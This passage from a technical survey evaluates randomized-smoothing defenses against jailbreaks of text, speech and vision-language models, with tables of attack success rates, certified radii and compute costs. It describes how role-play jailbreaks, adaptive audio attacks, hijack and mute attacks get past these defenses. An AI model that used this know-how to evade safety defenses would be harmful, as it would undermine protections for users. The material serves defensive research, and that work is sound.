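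In Robey and colleagues' tests on 2023-era models, SmoothLLM worked well where the assumption roughly held. Strings of odd characters jailbroke Vicuna 98% of the time and Llama 2 51% of the time without the defense, and SmoothLLM with more than six copies cut both rates below 1%. Later tests on Vicuna found higher success rates with the defense, 7% in Hase and colleagues' experiments and 8.6% in Lin and colleagues'. Robey and colleagues also optimized strings against a simplified version of SmoothLLM, but these adaptive attacks were no stronger than the ordinary ones. SmoothLLM also halved the success rate of persuasive prompts on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but the guarantee does not explain these gains.

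### Allowing for attacks that survive

Even strings of odd characters do not fail as cleanly as the assumption requires. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed more and more characters in attacks on Vicuna and Llama 2 and found that the success rate fell gradually and did not reach zero. For random replacements on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

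so about 1.3% of attempts would succeed however many characters changed.

A weaker condition, $(k, \varepsilon)$-instability, replaces $k$-instability. An attack is $(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable if a copy with at least $k$ changes in the attack string leads to a jailbreak with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The probability that one copy is refused is then at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the probability that it has $k$ or more such changes. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives the original guarantee.

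In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organization wants the defense to succeed at least 95% of the time and accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The fitted curve falls below 5% at six changes, so $k = 6$. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defense changes 24. At least six of these changes land in the attack string 97.8% of the time, which gives a refusal probability of at least 0.93 per copy. They recommend ten copies, but by their formula three are enough for the defense to succeed 98.6% of the time.

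The formula's result is this generous because it assigns every attack the same 5% chance of surviving. The fitted curve is an average over many attacks, and the average would be the same if 5% of attack strings survived every set of changes and the rest never did. In that case, no number of copies would stop the surviving 5%. To use the formula safely, an operator would need an upper limit on $\varepsilon$ for each attack, not only for the average. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their framework assumes the changes have fairly independent effects, and that the fitted curves may not carry over to other attacks or to models larger than the 7-billion-parameter ones they tested.

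### When scrambling leaves the attack intact

An audit from August 2026 tested SmoothLLM on attacks that clearly violate its assumption. *Breaking the Assumptions* used 100 publicly circulating jailbreak prompts based on role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings. It ran them on six open-weight text models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using ten copies with 10% of the characters replaced. The attack success rates were:

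| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0% | 4% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% |
| Mean | 13.3% | 15.2% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the defense. Semantic smoothing rewrites the copies in ways meant to preserve the request's meaning, instead of scrambling their characters, but this did not help on average either. Its mean success rate was 16.0%.

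The increase for Phi-4 is the most surprising result. *Breaking the Assumptions* hypothesizes that scrambling leaves the meaning of the attack intact but damages the surface features of the text that the model learned to refuse. A strongly trained model would still refuse, but a model on the borderline between refusing and complying could comply. If this is right, heavier scrambling should make borderline models even less safe, which would be easy to test.

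The increase has at least two other possible explanations. If Phi-4 complied with most copies of certain prompts, taking the majority response would make it comply with those prompts more consistently, even if the noise had no effect on safety. Running one scrambled copy per prompt would help separate the effect of the noise from that of the vote. The increase could also be due to chance. Its p-value is about 0.03, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, and it is the largest increase among 30 combinations of model and defense.

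The audit is indirect evidence about spoken requests, because Gaussian noise does not misspell words and an audio-language model may respond to it quite differently. But the central problem still applies, because if the noise is mild enough for the model to understand a harmless request, the model will usually understand a persuasive story too.

### What newer guarantees require

Delattre and colleagues consider attackers who change text and an image together. Their certificate applies to LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels text-image pairs as safe or unsafe, not to an assistant's replies. The attacker may add up to a fixed number of tokens to the end of the text and change the image within an L2 radius. Within those limits, an input labeled "unsafe" is guaranteed to keep that label.

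Much of the method's reach comes from its low voting threshold. The smoothed classifier labels a combination unsafe if the probability of that label on noised copies exceeds 0.000046, or about one in 22,000. By the formula for changed thresholds, a picture labeled unsafe on half its noised copies has a certified radius of $3.9\sigma$ when the text is fixed, whereas a majority vote would certify nothing. The low threshold also creates a high risk of false alarms. If LLaVA-Guard wrongly flagged a harmless combination on only 0.1% of noised copies, the smoothed classifier would still label it unsafe.

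Even with this threshold, the guarantee covers only short additions to the text. The method certified an average of about three added tokens on text-image pairs that are unsafe only in combination, measured over 100 examples for which at least one of the compared methods could certify something. It could certify almost nothing with five or more added tokens. When the attacker could replace existing words instead, the average fell to 0.33 tokens, since changing one or two tokens is often enough to change the model's decision. Wrapping a harmful request in a story adds many more tokens than the method can certify. The same mathematics could cover a voice assistant that receives sound and text together, but the experiments include no audio, and the sound would still have the small radius calculated above.

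Lin and colleagues' disrupt-and-rectify smoothing scrambles each copy of a text prompt and then repairs it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it. The guarantee their paper claims holds only if each copy leads to a refusal with a probability well above one half, which is the voting condition given earlier. The theorem does not show that this condition holds for any particular attack.

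To connect the condition to the amount of scrambling, Lin and colleagues assume that the refusal probability rises at least in proportion to the share of the prompt, $q$, that they change:

$$r(q) \ge r(0) + Lq$$

$L$ is called a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a function can change, and this inequality needs a lower limit. Using a lower limit amounts to assuming that scrambling disrupts the attack. For a semantic attack that survives scrambling, $L$ could be close to zero, and the amount of scrambling required would then exceed the whole prompt.

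In experiments on Vicuna, the method's best version cut the success rate of persuasive prompts from 98% to 20%, or to 22% when the attacker could adapt the prompts to the defense. It did less well against AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that automatically finds and combines jailbreak strategies. That attack still succeeded 38% of the time on both Vicuna and Qwen2.5, and 31% on GPT-3.5. If every prompt had met the condition for a 95% guarantee, these rates would have been around 5% or less.

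## Measured results on speech and multimodal models

No study appears to have shown that voting over noised copies protects a voice assistant better than a single noised copy does. To show this, an experiment would have to use audio, vote over the replies, test against an attacker who knows the defense, and compare one copy with many. The closest studies each meet some of these conditions. Peri and colleagues added noise to each recording once, as did *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025). Su and colleagues used voting, but only on images. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested several systems on speech, but it is unclear whether the one most like a smoothed assistant used voting.

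| Study | Audio? | Vote over replies? | Adaptive attack? | One copy against many? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peri and colleagues | yes | no | on one model | no |
| Djanibekov and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
| Su and colleagues | no | yes, ten replies | no | no |
| Shamsaie and Modarressi, input smoothing | yes | not stated | yes | no |
| Shamsaie and Modarressi, noise-trained model | yes | no | yes | no |
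| Shamsaie and Modarressi, certified version | yes | yes, 1,000 draws | no attack reported | no |

### What one noised copy achieves

Peri and colleagues first attacked their four speech models with no defense in place. They then added Gaussian noise to the attacked recordings and counted how many still got an answer that was both unsafe and relevant.

| Noise added | Attack success, lowest and highest of four models |
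|---|---|
| None | 90.3–93.9% |
| 60 dB below the speech | 2.9–8.1% |
| 48 dB | 0–4.4% |
| 30 dB | 0–2.2% |
| 24 dB | 0–2.5% |

Noise 60 dB below the speech stopped more than nine in ten attacks, though it was only slightly louder than the attacks, which averaged 62 to 68 dB below the speech. Much of this is probably because Peri and colleagues stopped each attack at the first harmful reply. That leaves the recording barely past the point where the model switches from refusing to complying, so a small random change can easily push it back. Under louder noise, about 2% of attacks still appeared to succeed, but some of these successes may come from the noise itself, because random noise alone also made these models answer a few questions they would normally refuse.

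No certificate would have guaranteed this result. In a five-second recording with noise 60 dB below the speech, an attack 64 dB below the speech has a norm of about $178\sigma$, but 1,000 unanimous copies certify a radius of only $2.46\sigma$. Even with louder noise, 24 dB below the speech, the same attack has a norm of $2.8\sigma$, which is just outside the certified radius.

Djanibekov and colleagues got a similar result on Qwen2-Audio, an open model they had not trained. Their attacks used 246 harmful requests in three synthetic voices and succeeded 79.5% of the time. After they added white noise, the success rate fell to between 1.4% and 4.1%, depending on the noise level.

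Djanibekov and colleagues' judge may overstate how well the defense works, because it counts any reply without a phrase such as "Sure" or "Here is the" as safe. They acknowledge that this can include irrelevant and meaningless replies. At the loudest setting, Qwen2-Audio got 28% of words wrong when transcribing ordinary recordings, so some of the "safe" replies probably came from a model that had misheard the request.

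Adding noise does not stop every attack that alters the sound. *GRM* (2026) found that on Qwen2-Audio, using one noised copy of a request barely lowered the success of an attack built to work across many requests and raised the success of two other attacks.

### When the attacker expects the noise

Peri and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which takes the noise into account, on one of their models with the noise at 24 dB. It succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 2.5% for ordinary attacks.

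The adaptive attacks were much louder, with the added sound averaging 10 dB below the speech, compared with about 60 dB below it when the model had no defense. That is roughly 300 times the amplitude, and a listener would clearly hear something wrong. Part of the difference comes from the attack settings. Peri and colleagues made each step of the attack ten times larger because smaller steps did not work well against the noise, and that alone can make the added sound 20 dB louder. An attacker who spent more time might find a quieter sound that works.

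The 68.2% could underestimate what an attacker can do. The attack ran for at most 100 steps, and Peri and colleagues warn that a longer attack could succeed more often. They also do not mention averaging over several noise draws at each step, a technique that strengthened Olivier and Raj's attacks on a speech recognizer.

The attack success rate could also overstate how often attacks would get past a vote. If each step drew fresh noise and the attack stopped at the first harmful reply, some of the successes were lucky draws, and another noised copy of the same recording might have led to a refusal. A vote would overrule these cases. Replaying each finished attack with fresh noise would have been an easy way to measure how common they are and to test whether many copies are better than one.

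Djanibekov and colleagues did not run an adaptive test. They computed the attacks on the undefended model and applied the defenses afterwards, so the attacker could not prepare for the noise. Their claim that the defenses hold up against a highly capable attacker rests on the attacker being able to see inside the model.

### Ten noised pictures

SmoothGuard, a defense by Su and colleagues, uses many noised copies of the input. It clusters ten replies and returns one from the larger cluster. Su and colleagues leave tests on audio to future work.

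One experiment paired harmful written prompts from MM-SafetyBench, a safety test for models that accept pictures, with a single adversarial picture. Llama Guard classified each reply as safe or unsafe. With noise at $\sigma = 0.1$, the attack success rate, averaged over seven kinds of harm, fell from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL. On LLaVA-1.5 the effect varied a lot by topic. The success rate fell from 51.3% to 16.9% for fraud prompts, but only from 54.1% to 45.9% for sexual content.

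The attack rarely succeeded on Qwen2.5-VL even without the defense, so the result for this model is based on very few successful attacks. Given the number of prompts in each category of the benchmark, the reported rates correspond to 22 successes out of 833 without the defense and 10 with it.

Su and colleagues also varied the noise from $\sigma = 0.05$ to $\sigma = 0.5$ on part of the benchmark. The attack succeeded 58.8% of the time without the defense, 30.9% at $\sigma = 0.1$, and 25.8% at $\sigma = 0.3$, the lowest rate. Adding more noise beyond that brought no consistent gain. These rates match 57, 30 and 25 successes out of 97 prompts, the size of the benchmark's illegal-activity category. If the test used that category, the results at $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$ differ by only five prompts. The main results for that category, also at $\sigma = 0.1$, match 28 successes, so two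 runs of the same test seem to have differed by two successes.

None of these experiments separates the effect of voting from the effect of the noise. The sweep used all ten replies at every noise level, and there is no test with only one noised picture. Su and colleagues write that voting reduces variation between runs, but they give no figures for this.

The averages don't show whether the vote helped either. A single noised copy might lead to a harmful reply 25% of the time on average. If every prompt had this same 25% chance, a majority vote over nine copies would cut the rate to 5%. But if a quarter of the prompts always led to harmful replies and the rest never did, the vote would leave the rate at 25%. A final rate of 23.5% is therefore possible whether or not the vote helped. For text, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports SmoothLLM's results by number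 of copies, but this comparison is missing for pictures and speech.

Su and colleagues prepared the adversarial picture in advance, and they report no adaptive attack, in which the attacker would optimize the picture against the noise and the clustering.

### Adding noise inside the codec

In September 2026, Shamsaie and Modarressi published the most thorough tests on speech. They used psychoacoustically aligned latent smoothing (PALS) to defend a full-duplex agent, a voice assistant that listens and speaks at the same time. The agent has 7 billion parameters and follows the design of Moshi, an open speech model.

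The agent receives sound through a codec, a program that compresses audio into a stream of codes. An encoder turns each second of sound into 12.5 latent frames, each a vector of 512 numbers. A quantizer then approximates each frame using eight codebooks, each a fixed list of 2,048 vectors. It picks the nearest vector from the first codebook, uses the second to approximate the remainder, and continues through the eighth. The agent receives only the eight resulting codes for each frame, so an attack on the sound has no effect unless it changes at least one code.

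All the frames that share the same nearest vector in the first codebook form a cell. Inside a cell, the frames of ordinary speech vary more in some directions than in others. Shamsaie and Modarressi measured this variation on 20 hours of recordings and gave their noise the same shape, making it stronger in the directions where frames vary most. Their reasoning is that an attack has to push frames across cell boundaries, and that it will tend to do so along these directions. If $z_t$ is a frame and $\Sigma$ describes the shape of the noise for its cell, the noised frame is

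$$\tilde{z}_t = z_t + \sigma \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

$\Sigma$ is scaled so that the average variance over all directions is 1, and $\sigma$ is set to 0.25. The noised frame then goes back through the quantizer, so the agent always receives valid codes.

During training, they also add noise to the waveform. This noise follows the masking threshold, the level below which the speech hides another sound from a listener. The training objective has two parts:

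$$\text{loss} = \text{usual training loss} + 4 \times \text{KL}\big(\text{output on clean codes} \,\|\, \text{output on noised codes}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how much the noise changes the agent's predicted output, so the second part trains the agent to respond to a noised recording as it would to the clean one. Training does not include any attacks.

### Attacks on the speech agent

The attacker in these tests knows both the agent and its defense, and may add any sound that stays below the masking threshold. Shamsaie and Modarressi tried three kinds of attack: a jailbreak, which gets the agent to comply with a harmful request; a hijack, which makes it give a response the attacker chose; and a mute attack, which keeps it silent. The table gives success rates when the added sound may reach the masking threshold, which they call 0 dB.

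| Defense | Jailbreak | Hijack | Mute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| Noise-removal filter | 44.6% | 53.7% | 49.2% |
| Training with plain Gaussian noise | 33.0% | 41.5% | 39.8% |
| Input smoothing | 24.4% | 28.9% | 26.1% |
| Training on attacked recordings | 15.8% | 19.4% | 17.2% |
| PALS training | 9.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |

The PALS result of 9.1% involves no voting. The trained agent answers each request once, from the original recording, with no noise added. It is good evidence for training with noise, but not evidence for or against voting. The same was true of Olivier and Raj's noise-trained speech recognizer.

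Input smoothing is much closer to the defense that randomized smoothing would provide, and it cut jailbreaks by about two thirds. Shamsaie and Modarressi cite Olivier and Raj's work on speech recognizers as its source, but do not say how many noised copies it used under attack or whether it voted over the agent's replies. A word-by-word vote cannot combine free-form replies, so the method must have changed. If input smoothing did vote over judged replies, its 24.4% attack success rate is the only one here for a voice assistant that votes. If it added noise once, the figure is another single-copy result like those of Peri and colleagues.

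The strength of the attack on this baseline is also uncertain. Shamsaie and Modarressi state that all the attacks were adaptive, with 1,000 steps and five restarts, but they do not say how many noise draws the attacker averaged over.

Removing parts of PALS one at a time made hijacks succeed more often. They succeeded 8.3% of the time against the full method, compared with 13.6% when the noise had equal strength in every direction, 14.9% without the noise on the waveform, and 12.7% without the KL term. Shaping the noise therefore seems to help, but PALS with unshaped noise still did far better than input smoothing. Weaker noise gave less protection, with hijacks succeeding 21.5% of the time at $\sigma = 0.0625$.

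A language model scored most of these attacks, and its scores could have been biased toward one defense. Shamsaie and Modarressi measured the mute attack without a language model, counting it as successful if the agent was active for less than 5% of a ten-second period. Its success rate still fell from 88.4% to 11.2%.

Shamsaie and Modarressi do not report how often the agent refused harmless requests before or after training. The omission matters because an agent that had learned to refuse more requests of every kind would also have a low jailbreak rate.

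### The version that votes

A second version of the system, PALS-Certify, does vote. It adds fresh noise to the latent frames 1,000 times, a judge sorts each reply into one of nine intents, and the most common intent wins. The certificate follows from Cohen and colleagues' theorem after rescaling each direction by the strength of its noise. If $\delta_z$ is the change that an attack makes to the latent frames, the winning intent stays the same as long as

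$$\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta_z\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

A change counts less against the radius in directions where the noise is stronger. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the largest radius this setup can certify is 0.616, which requires all 1,000 replies to agree. A radius of 0.5 requires at least 991 replies with the same intent. Shamsaie and Modarressi report that 47.0% of decisions were correct and certified at a radius of 0.5, compared with 31.5% for input smoothing.

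The comparison with input smoothing is difficult to interpret because the units are unclear. Shamsaie and Modarressi's results table labels the radius of 0.5 as an ordinary straight-line distance. With a maximum rescaled radius of 0.616, a straight-line radius of 0.5 is possible only if the noise in its weakest direction has at least 66% of the average variance. But they describe the latent frames as varying very unevenly and match the noise to that variation, so the 0.5 may be a rescaled distance. They also do not explain how they measured a certificate for noise on the waveform at a radius in the latent space.

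The certificate also has a problem in a working assistant. The proof requires a fixed noise shape, which Shamsaie and Modarressi take from the original recording. A deployed assistant receives only the attacked recording, whose frames may lie in different cells, and it has no way to look up the original's shape. Using one shape for all recordings would solve this. Shamsaie and Modarressi allow for that option but do not say whether they used it to get the 47.0%.

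### From a latent radius to a sound

A radius in the latent space does not tell an operator how loud an attack can be. To convert it, Shamsaie and Modarressi need to know how much the encoder can magnify a change in the waveform. If the encoder never magnifies a change by more than a factor $L$, then a latent radius $R$ covers every change to the waveform with a norm up to

$$\frac{R}{L}$$

They estimated this factor on 10,000 five-second segments by finding the direction in which the encoder was most sensitive to a tiny change. The median was 2.4 and the 95th percentile was 3.7. Using 3.7, the largest certified radius corresponds to a waveform norm of about 0.17, which they estimate is 26 dB below the masking threshold.

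This conversion is heuristic because 3.7 is not an upper limit, and one segment in twenty had a higher value. The estimate also describes the encoder's sensitivity only near the tested recordings, and an attacker can look for places where the encoder is more sensitive. If the true factor for some recording is twice as large, the certificate covers audio perturbations only up to a level 6 dB lower. The guarantee in the latent space still holds, but it doesn't establish how much an attacker can safely be allowed to change the audio.

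Even if the estimate is right, the certificate covers none of the study's attacks, which ran from −20 to 0 dB. The faintest attack had twice the maximum amplitude the certificate covers, and the loudest had 20 times that maximum. Shamsaie and Modarressi acknowledge this and call the certificate a guaranteed floor.

Shamsaie and Modarressi point out that the measured protection extends far beyond that floor, with hijack rates below 9% across the whole range of attacks. But they measured all the attack success rates for PALS on the trained agent that answers once, and computed all its certificates for the version that votes. They report no attack on the voting version, so it is unknown how well it would resist attacks outside its certified radius.

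### Clean speech under noise

Noise also affects ordinary users. Peri and colleagues asked three of their models 100 harmless questions and counted the helpful answers.

| Model | No noise | Noise at 60 dB | Noise at 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Flan-T5 | 42 | 35 | 30 |
| Built on Mistral | 79 | 70 | 71 |
| Built on Mistral, with extra safety training | 81 | 73 | 69 |

The reported drop in helpfulness from noise was at most 15% for the stronger models and nearly 30% for the weakest. Oddly, the two Mistral models did about as badly with noise at 60 dB as at 30 dB, even though the 60 dB noise is fainter, with only about a thirtieth of the amplitude. Noise that faint should hardly affect how well a model understands speech. Some of the loss may be chance variation in the replies or in the judge's ratings, which repeated runs without noise would have revealed.

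Djanibekov and colleagues used much louder noise, and performance dropped much more. They measured word error rates on audiobook recordings and used a language model to score answers to general questions about audio on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Defense on Qwen2-Audio | Attacks stopped | Word error, clear recordings | Word error, harder recordings | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 6.77 |
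| Noise, level 5/255 | 97.6% | 7.3% | 21.3% | 5.96 |
| Noise, level 15/255 | 98.6% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 5.47 |
| Noise, level 25/255 | 95.9% | 27.9% | 58.1% | 5.25 |
| Noise-removal filter | 99.2% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 6.28 |

The faintest noise stopped nearly all the attacks, and louder noise mostly added errors. Even the faintest noise, about 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, was several times louder than any Peri and colleagues used, assuming ordinary speech levels. Much of the damage the noise did to clean speech was probably unnecessary against attacks that do not anticipate the defense.

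In this table, the noise-removal filter stopped more attacks and did less harm to clean speech. But the ranking reversed when Shamsaie and Modarressi tested attackers who knew the defense. Jailbreaks then succeeded 44.6% of the time against their noise-removal filter and 24.4% against input smoothing. The two results aren't directly comparable because the filters and models differed, but an attacker can plan around a predictable filter more easily than around fresh noise.

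Input smoothing had the worst results on clean speech of all the defenses that Shamsaie and Modarressi tested:

| Defense | Speech quality (out of 5) | Word error | Turn-taking score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.91 | 7.4% | 0.71 |
| Input smoothing | 3.62 | 9.8% | 0.65 |
| Training on attacked recordings | 3.70 | 8.9% | 0.69 |
| PALS training | 3.82 | 7.7% | 0.70 |

The quality score automatically estimates how natural the agent's speech sounds. The turn-taking score measures how well the agent times its speech, and none of the other defenses lowered it below 0.69. Noise fills the pauses that signal the user has finished, which may explain the drop. PALS training largely avoided these declines because the trained agent receives the original recording. The study doesn't report clean-speech results for PALS-Certify.

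Voting might recover some of the accuracy lost to noise, as Olivier and Raj's word vote did for transcripts. For models that reply to audio or images, voting has been measured only on images. Su and colleagues found that SmoothGuard slightly improved Qwen2.5-VL's answers to yes-or-no questions about images and slightly worsened LLaVA-1.5's. SmoothGuard always generates one of its ten replies from the original image, which should help preserve normal answers. Noise may do more harm with speech, because a single misheard word can change a request.

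### Newer comparisons leave voting out

Recent comparisons of audio defenses provide little evidence about those that add noise. The May 2026 survey by Feng and colleagues lists only two defenses that add Gaussian noise, those of Peri and colleagues and Su and colleagues, and its own experiments on ten models include neither. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares five defenses for audio-language models, all of them either cautionary prompts or filters on the reply. It includes noise as one of several audio edits that an attacker may try.

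*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that defenses developed for older audio attacks or text jailbreaks are "largely ineffective" against jailbreaks designed for audio-language models. The paper's defense adds a carefully chosen sound that activates the model's safety training, whereas smoothing adds random noise.

In *AEGIS*, the most recent of these comparisons, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that when a jailbreak succeeds, the middle layers of an audio-language model often still contain a signal that the request is harmful, but the later layers fail to turn it into a refusal. Their defense detects this signal and strengthens refusal only when the risk looks high. They compared it on Qwen2-Audio with six other defenses, none of which used random noise or voting. The table shows the share of unsafe replies on three sets of attacks.

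| Defense on Qwen2-Audio | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Change in harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | |
| ALMGuard | 13.1% | 22.7% | 43.6% | +12.0 points |
| AEGIS | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | +5.3 points |

The attacks include rewording, other languages and conversations between several speakers. Most of them lie far outside any radius that smoothing could certify. AEGIS handled them well, even though Liao and colleagues left each set of attacks out of training before testing on it. They did not test AEGIS against attackers who know about the defense, and only operators with access to the model's internals can use it.

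ALMGuard did not reduce unsafe replies on any of the three sets, although Jin and colleagues had presented it as a successful defense. Their results may still be correct, because the attacks and training data were different, but a defense that works in its developers' tests can fail in someone else's. So far, PALS has been tested only by its developers.

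## What the extra copies cost

Every noised copy needs its own run of the model. Answering a request takes $N$ copies, perhaps nine or ten, and the model must process them on every request while the user waits. Certifying it takes $n$ copies, usually hundreds or thousands, but this gives a proof about one recording and the operator can run it overnight.

### The best a unanimous vote can do

Suppose all $n$ copies of a request lead to a refusal. A label with per-copy probability $p$ appears $n$ times in a row with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives a Clopper-Pearson bound of $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the largest possible radius is

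$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right)$$

At $\alpha = 0.001$, nine copies are too few to certify anything. If $p = 0.5$, all nine would be refused with probability 1/512, which is above $\alpha$. With ten copies, that probability falls to 1/1,024, just below $\alpha$, so ten refusals barely rule out $p = 0.5$.

| Copies, all with the same label | $\alpha = 0.001$ | $\alpha = 0.01$ | $\alpha = 0.05$ |
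|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | $0.25\sigma$ | $0.57\sigma$ |
| 10 | $0.003\sigma$ | $0.33\sigma$ | $0.65\sigma$ |
| 100 | $1.50\sigma$ | $1.70\sigma$ | $1.89\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $2.46\sigma$ | $2.60\sigma$ | $2.75\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $3.20\sigma$ | $3.31\sigma$ | $3.43\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | $3.81\sigma$ | $3.91\sigma$ | $4.01\sigma$ |

These radii are maximums, and even a single copy with a different result lowers them. If 99 of 100 copies are refused, the radius at $\alpha = 0.001$ drops from $1.50\sigma$ to $1.35\sigma$.

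Cohen and colleagues use the same formula to show how slowly the radius grows with the number of copies. A radius of $\sigma$ takes 40 unanimous copies, $2\sigma$ takes 301, $3\sigma$ takes about 5,100 and $4\sigma$ about 218,000. The gains shrink faster when measured in decibels. Going from 100 copies to 1,000 extends the certificate to sounds 4.3 dB louder, going to 10,000 adds another 2.3 dB, and going to 100,000 adds 1.5 dB.

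Raising $\alpha$ helps most when there are few copies. With 10,000 copies, going from 0.001 to 0.05 raises the ceiling by only 7%. Cohen and colleagues, who used 100,000 copies, likewise found that $\alpha$ made little difference to their certified accuracy. With ten copies, the same change raises the ceiling from almost zero to $0.65\sigma$. But at $\alpha = 0.05$, as many as one certificate in twenty may be false, which is a weak guarantee for a safety property.

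The minimum number of copies also depends on how an author defines $\alpha$. *Breaking the Assumptions* states that a unanimous vote needs at least six copies at $\alpha = 0.05$. That figure comes from a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% error probability equally between the upper and lower bounds. A certificate needs only the lower bound, so the full 5% can go to that bound, and five copies are enough.

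### A law for the sample size

Most votes are not unanimous. For the general case, Seferis and colleagues derive a rule for how much radius an operator loses by using fewer copies. They approximate the Clopper-Pearson bound with a normal distribution:

$$\text{lower bound} \approx \hat{p} - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of votes, and $z$ is 3.29 at $\alpha = 0.001$. They put this into the radius formula and average over many inputs, assuming that nearly all of them have a $p$ above 0.7. The average radius with $n$ copies, as a share of the average radius with unlimited copies, is then about

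$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. The law therefore predicts that 100 copies yield 49% of the radius from 10,000 copies and 55% of the radius from 1,000. In the experiments on LLaVA 1.6 with noised pictures, the measured shares were about 50% and 60%. For fewer than 30 copies, the law gives a meaningless negative result, so it can't be used for the small votes that answer requests.

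The ratio is an average and varies between inputs, although Seferis and colleagues write that it holds for each one. If 95% of the copies lead to a refusal, 100 copies give about 64% of the radius that 10,000 give. If 70% do, 100 copies give about a fifth.

Using fewer copies reduces certified accuracy less than it reduces the certified radius. With 80 to 100 copies, accuracy was about 10% lower than with 1,000 and 15% lower than with 10,000. An operator who wants to know what share of requests can be certified at all, and doesn't need the largest radius for each, can therefore use far fewer copies.

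### Running the copies together

The copies do not depend on one another, so a server can process them as a batch. When a graphics processor (GPU) generates text for a single user, much of its capacity sits idle, and extra copies can use it at little cost in time. Seferis and colleagues timed this on four A100 GPUs:

| Noised copies | Time | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 50 | 1.6 s | 0.03 s at 50 copies |
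| 100 | 2.8 s | 0.03 s |
| 1,000 | 38 s | 0.04 s |

Once the hardware is at capacity, processing time grows at least in proportion to the number of copies. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take more than six minutes. Seferis and colleagues expect that doubling the number of GPUs would halve these times.

Smoothing an image classifier takes far less compute. Cohen and colleagues certified an ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies in 110 seconds on one older GPU, and predicted a label from 100 copies in 0.15 seconds. Their certification run processed about 140 times as many copies per second per GPU as the vision-language model did, because a classifier produces its label in one pass, while a language model generates a reply token by token.

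A commercial service may not have the idle capacity that lets the first 50 copies run in almost no extra time. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that production servers group requests from different users into one batch. Other users' requests then fill that capacity, and ten noised copies of one request take places that could have served nine other people.

### Ten copies of a spoken request

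Feng and colleagues measured how long ten open audio-language models take to reply, running one request at a time on consumer GPUs. For harmful spoken requests without an attack, the models averaged 2.3 seconds and the judge 0.7 seconds. Replies that comply are longer than refusals, averaging 276 tokens against 78, and take more time. The table applies these times to a vote over ten copies.

| Request | One reply, no judge | Ten copies in sequence | Ten copies in parallel | Total computing time, either way |
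|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, average | 2.3 s | 30 s | 3.0 s | 30 s |
| Refused by every model | 2.1 s | 28 s | 2.8 s | 28 s |
| Answered by every model | 5.4 s | 63 s | 6.3 s | 63 s |

Running the copies in parallel on separate machines removes nearly all the extra delay but none of the extra computation, which is 12 to 13 times that of a single unjudged reply. Batching them on one machine would reduce the total if that machine had spare capacity.

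The parallel times are slightly too low, because a full vote can't finish until the slowest of the ten replies arrives. If nine copies lead to short refusals and the tenth to a long answer, the user waits for the long answer even though it cannot change the result.

Certifying the same request would require 1,000 copies, which would take about 50 minutes to process in sequence. Batching can cut that time greatly, as Seferis and colleagues showed with their 38-second result, but 38 seconds is still too long to wait for a voice assistant to reply.

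### Why the assistant has to stay silent

Voice assistants usually start talking before they have finished composing the reply, so the delay users notice is the time to the first sound. Voting removes this advantage because the system must wait for the result to determine whether to refuse and which copy's reply to play. If it spoke sooner, it could not take back an instruction it had already read aloud. The 3.0 seconds in the table should therefore be compared with the assistant's normal pause before speaking. Shamsaie and Modarressi describe full-duplex models as responding in under a second.

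Voting is also harder in full-duplex conversation, where the assistant listens while it speaks, because there may be no finished recording to vote on. OpenAI offers developers a full-duplex model, described in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (September 2026), that can murmur agreement, pause or give way when the user interrupts. If the user adds "actually, make that Tuesday" while the assistant is processing ten noised copies of a request, all ten replies will be out of date and the vote will have to start again.

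Running ten live conversations in parallel would not solve this. The assistant might start speaking at a different moment in each one, and the user would hear and respond to only one of them. In the other nine, the user's reply would answer something the assistant had not said.

An assistant can cover a short wait with a phrase such as "let me check". This is safe if the phrase is the same for every request, because an attacker can't change it. It makes a three-second wait tolerable, though it would become tiresome in a long conversation.

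The delay from voting matters less for actions than for conversation. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live-1 can delegate deeper reasoning and actions to other models and tools. An operator could skip the vote during conversation and hold it only before a payment or message goes out. The vote would then protect those actions but not what the assistant says.

### What a provider charges

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, gives these rates per million tokens:

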